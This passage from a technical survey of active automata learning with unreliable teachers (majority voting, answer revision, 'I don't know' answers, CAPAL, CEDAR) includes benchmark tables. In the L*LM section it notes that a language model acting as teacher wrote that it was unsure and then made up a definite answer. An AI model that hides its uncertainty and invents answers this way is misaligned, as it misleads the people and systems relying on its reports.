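The learner can ask a question a third time only when the first two answers differ. This gives the same majorities as always asking three times but takes about 46 answers instead of 66. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) explains that independent repeats effectively turn a noisy learning problem into a noise-free one.

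However, p has to be below one half for every question, not just on average. If the teacher gets a particular trace wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, 30 times each whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, and most of the answers were wrong for several of the numbers.

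Repeating a question doesn't help against systematic forgetting either. People may also remember their first answer and stick to it, in which case the repeats are not independent and the table's figures are too optimistic.

### Revising stored answers when they conflict

Engineers who learn models of software over unreliable connections usually repeat each test and pass the majority result to the learner. If they repeat it too few times, an error gets through and the learner can't recover from it, but too many repeats make the learner run out of time. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets some errors through and corrects them later.

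A component called the Reviser sits between the learner and the system. It stores all observations in a tree, in which tests with the same beginning share a branch. When a new observation contradicts the tree, the Reviser keeps either the most recent answer, which makes sense if the system may have changed, or the most frequent one, which makes sense if the errors are random. It then restarts the learner and answers its questions from the tree, so the restart requires no repeated tests.

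Ferreira and colleagues tested this on models of 36 real systems with 4 to 66 states. Each symbol sent or received had a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of being replaced at random, so longer tests were less reliable. Learners with the Reviser found the correct model in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for learners that used only majority votes. Much of the gain came from needing fewer repeats.

The Reviser guarantees that the learner's observations are consistent, but not that they are correct. It can also act only when observations conflict. These systems produce an output at every step, so two tests that begin the same way can conflict even if they continue differently. With one verdict per execution, a conflict arises only if the learner asks about the same execution twice and gets different answers. A household robot could get more chances to find conflicts by asking after each event whether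 everything is still fine, since many executions begin the same way. Even then, repeating the same wrong answer to the same question would not create a conflict.

### Dropping answers that contradict each other

Answers to different questions can also contradict each other. Suppose the teacher accepts "bowl, plate" and rejects "plate, bowl", but says that "plate, bowl" is the better of the two. If the teacher never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one, at least one of these answers is wrong.

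When no automaton fits all the answers, the SAT solver used by Ameesh Shah and colleagues can return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all hold at once. Their learner drops the answers that produced those constraints and continues. It could instead show them to the teacher and ask for a correction, which seems better when the teacher is a person. If only one of the three answers above is wrong, dropping all three throws away two correct ones. The core isn't necessarily the smallest contradictory set, so the learner may drop even more correct answers.

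The same method is meant to handle cyclic preferences, in which the teacher prefers trace A to B, B to C, and C to A. But under the paper's constraints, a cycle only forces the three traces to have the same label, so the solver detects the contradiction only if other answers give them different labels. Shah and colleagues also describe checking the preference graph for cycles, which finds the contradiction directly.

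In a test on one of the Tomita languages with a simulated teacher, the learner needed more questions when the teacher was wrong more often, because it had to keep replacing answers it had dropped. A final round of random tests can make the result probably approximately correct, provided the answers to those tests are reliable.

Wrong labels produce a contradiction only if the same trace gets two different labels or the learner limits the size of the automaton. The forgetful teacher's answers all fit a small automaton with a deadline, so the learner has no reason to drop any of them.

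### Letting the teacher say "I don't know"

An unsure teacher can do less harm by leaving a question unanswered than by guessing. In *Learning Minimal Deterministic Automata from Inexperienced Teachers* (2012), Leucker and Neider survey ways to find a smallest automaton from teachers who leave some questions unanswered. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager present a newer algorithm in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) and note that the survey included no implementation or benchmarks.

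The main change to L* is that some cells of the observation table stay blank. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) summarises an algorithm by Mark Moeller and colleagues in which a SAT solver fills the blanks so that the table yields an automaton. If that is impossible, the algorithm adds another history to the table. The learner asks whether the automaton agrees with everything the teacher knows, instead of making an equivalence query.

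The forgetful teacher example shows how much this can help. Suppose the teacher remembers a plate for only two events but knows this, and says "I don't know" whenever a forgotten plate could change the verdict. The teacher still judges every trace of up to three events correctly, and the correct rule is the only three-state automaton that fits those verdicts. If the learner treated "I don't know" as "no", it would learn the four-state automaton with the invented deadline.

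Stan and colleagues also let the teacher give partial information of the form "if this trace is acceptable, so is that one". Someone who hasn't decided whether the bowl may go first may still be sure that if "bowl, plate" is acceptable, so is "plate, bowl". This is the same constraint that Ameesh Shah and colleagues derive from a preference. Stan and colleagues put all the constraints into one SAT problem, and tested the method on software verification problems with a program as the teacher.

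Letting teachers answer "I don't know" helps only when they notice their own uncertainty, which they may not do, because someone who has forgotten the plate may be quite sure there never was one.

### A language model that may be unsure

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the teacher. The model reads a description of the task and judges whether traces are acceptable. The system restricts the model's final answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure". In early experiments without the "unsure" option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer.

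The task was Ameesh Shah and colleagues' lava task, in which a wet robot has to dry off before charging. The learner also had two demonstrations. In one, the robot slips into the water, then detours to the dryer instead of going straight to the charging point. The detour makes sense if charging while wet is unacceptable, so the learner proposes a negative label for the direct route. In each round, it combines these proposed labels with the model's answers, builds an automaton, and scores the automaton by its size and how well it explains the demonstrations.

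When the learner asked the model no questions, it never found an automaton that scored as well as the correct one within the allowed rounds. With more questions, scores improved and many runs found exactly the correct automaton. The demonstrations still mattered, because the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds even when the description included all the rules.

Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results, particularly for L*, even though the L* version counted "unsure" as "no". A learner that asked only about distinguishing traces, and skipped the question when the model was unsure, did as well as L* or better. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues think this is because L* asks many questions that are of little use, and each one is another chance for a wrong answer. The experiments covered one small grid and one model, Mixtral-8x7B, which is now far from the state of the art. The system stores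 every answer, so a confident mistake remains unless the demonstrations contradict it.

### Comparing histories over many continuations

A single wrong answer can make L* separate two histories that belong together. CAPAL, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues, instead compares the histories over many continuations.

Let η be the teacher's error rate. If two histories belong in the same state, their verdicts on a continuation differ only when exactly one of the two answers is wrong. With independent errors, this happens with probability 2η(1 − η). CAPAL separates the histories only if the share of continuations with different verdicts exceeds

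2η(1 − η) + √(ln(2/α) / 2m),

where m is the number of continuations and α the accepted risk of separating two histories by mistake. (The square root has a preset upper limit, which is ignored here.)

For the lenient plate-and-bowl rule, there are 40 continuations of up to three events, including the empty one. The empty trace and "plate" should get different verdicts on the 18 in which a bowl comes before any plate. With an error rate of 5% and α = 0.05, the threshold is 31% different verdicts. The expected share is 46% for these two histories and 9.5% for two that belong together, so a few wrong answers are unlikely to change the result. But the comparison can take 80 answers, nearly four times as many as L* needed for the whole task with a perfect teacher.

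CAPAL then builds an automaton and makes an equivalence query. If a counterexample's label conflicts with the teacher's earlier answers, CAPAL uses the counterexample's label. If the counterexample reveals a missing distinction between histories, CAPAL adds the continuation that separates them. If it only shows that a state has the wrong verdict, CAPAL corrects the verdict without asking a batch of new questions, whose answers could introduce errors.

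Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds the correct automaton with high probability if fewer than half of the membership answers are wrong, the learner doesn't underestimate the error rate, and all equivalence queries are answered correctly. The last condition is the hardest for people to meet because they often approve faulty specifications.

In the experiments, GPT-4o answered membership queries from short descriptions of the rules, and a program that knew the correct automaton answered the equivalence queries. The table shows how often each algorithm learned exactly the right automaton. LearnAnyway, which Angluin and colleagues published in 1997, also uses counterexamples to correct earlier answers, but does not compare histories statistically.

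| How the model answered | Wrong answers | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| After reasoning step by step | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| With a second pass to check the reasoning | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
| With similar examples to compare | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| By writing a program once | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

CAPAL did best in every row except the third, where LearnAnyway led. The paper describes a collection of 200 automata, but all the success rates are multiples of 1/28, so they seem to come from 28 automata. If so, LearnAnyway led by a single automaton.

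Reducing the error rate helped at least as much as changing the algorithm. L* with the program as its teacher did better than CAPAL with the model's direct answers or its step-by-step reasoning. The program always gives the same answer to the same question, so all its errors are persistent. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues decided against using such a program because running generated code can be unsafe and the program may include details that are not in the description.

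Chen and colleagues also tested CAPAL with equivalence queries that sometimes missed an error in the automaton. When up to 10% of the queries missed one, CAPAL still succeeded in about 80–95% of runs, and repeating each query up to four times raised the success rate to close to 100%. Repetition may help less with people, because the simulated misses were independent, while a person who overlooks an error once may overlook it every time.

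Forgetting also makes the statistical comparison fail, because it biases the errors in one direction. The teacher who remembers a plate for three events judges every continuation of the history "plate, other, other, other" as if no plate had gone down. The history therefore matches the empty trace on all 40 continuations and differs from "plate" on 18 of them. CAPAL would put it in the wrong state. Testing more continuations would only make that state look more certain, and only a correct counterexample can fix the mistake.

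### Using failed executions as counterexamples

A robot can get some counterexamples by trying out what it has learned. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) applies CAPAL to an agent in the video game Minecraft. A language model, GPT-5.5, answers the membership queries, and CEDAR stores the model's first answer to each query and never repeats it. The agent then follows the learned automaton. If the automaton ends in an accepting state but the agent hasn't achieved its goal, the execution becomes a counterexample, and its label overrides the model's answer.

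CEDAR learns separate automata for skills, such as mining diamonds, and for constraints, such as sleeping at night, then combines them into one automaton that accepts only what both accept. In one test, the agent had to collect diamonds but sleep at night. The researchers compared CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two systems in which a language model writes programs for the agent, with and without added checks that the agent was sleeping at night. Each version had five trials.

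| System | Found a diamond | Obeyed the constraint | Both in one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager with checks | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CodeAct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeAct with checks | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CEDAR | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The checks took effect only when a program returned control, so a long-running program could keep working into the night. CEDAR tracks the constraint at every step. With five trials each, the 95% confidence intervals for the rate of doing both are wide (48–100% for CEDAR and 0–52% for the others). The comparison also shows the advantage of automata over programs and does not measure how much the handling of wrong answers contributed.

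The researchers put errors into correct skill automata to test how well executions reveal them. Executions exposed 94% of the errors on average, but only 49% for emerald ore. Errors that showed up only after a long series of events were harder to find.

Failed executions are a good way to correct skills because the game shows whether the agent has a diamond, but they can't show what a user meant by a constraint. Similarly, a robot that drops a bowl learns that its grip was wrong, but nothing fails when it puts down the bowl and plate in the wrong order. CEDAR can therefore also take counterexamples from people to correct constraints. In demonstrations with three constraints, one of the researchers supplied 8, 5 and 4 counterexamples. Chen and colleagues did not test what happens when human counterexamples are wrong, and CAPAL would accept them all as correct.

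The teachers in all these experiments were language models or programs, so the results may not carry over to people. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and its errors may follow different patterns from a person's. CAPAL's advantage over L* depends on the pattern of errors, so researchers would have to measure people's errors before relying on that advantage.

### Questions that demand less memory

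Instead of repairing the answers of a forgetful teacher, the learner can make its questions easier to answer.

Keeping traces short may reduce wrong answers. Roy and Huang's search already finds a shortest distinguishing trace. In a test of LearnAnyway with a language model, Chen and colleagues found that longer counterexamples led to more wrong answers during learning. None of the studies described here measured how trace length affects the automaton learned from a person.

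Short traces also can't reveal long-range requirements. If a household wants the bowl down within ten events of the plate, every trace of up to eleven events gets the same verdict with or without that deadline. A learner that asks only about traces this short will miss the deadline even if the teacher's memory is perfect. Leaving out uneventful steps can also hide timing requirements. The instructions in L\*LM merge repeated visits to the same kind of tile into one, which is harmless for the lava task but would hide any rule about how long something may take.

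Showing the teacher an event log allows longer traces. The robot could list "1. plate, 2. fork, 3. spoon, 4. knife, 5. bowl" next to the video of an execution, so the teacher doesn't have to remember the plate. CEDAR's interface lets people mark up recorded executions and event logs, but its developers didn't test whether this reduces mistakes. A log should help with forgetting, but probably less with judging an execution by its ending, since people did that even when they could see the discomfort scores.

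The robot could also pause at the decisive event and ask, "May I put the bowl down now?" It can use formula progression to find this event, which is the step after which one candidate can no longer be satisfied but another still can. A "no" would apply to every way of continuing from there, like a stop in a correction. Cakmak and Thomaz suggested asking about small parts of a task, but neither they nor the other studies described here tested whether pausing helps with forgetting.

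For the plate and the bowl, the robot should pause just before putting the bowl down, while the teacher can still see whether a plate is already on the table. Pauses, like stops, are of little use for finding omissions, so the robot would also have to ask at the end whether anything is missing.
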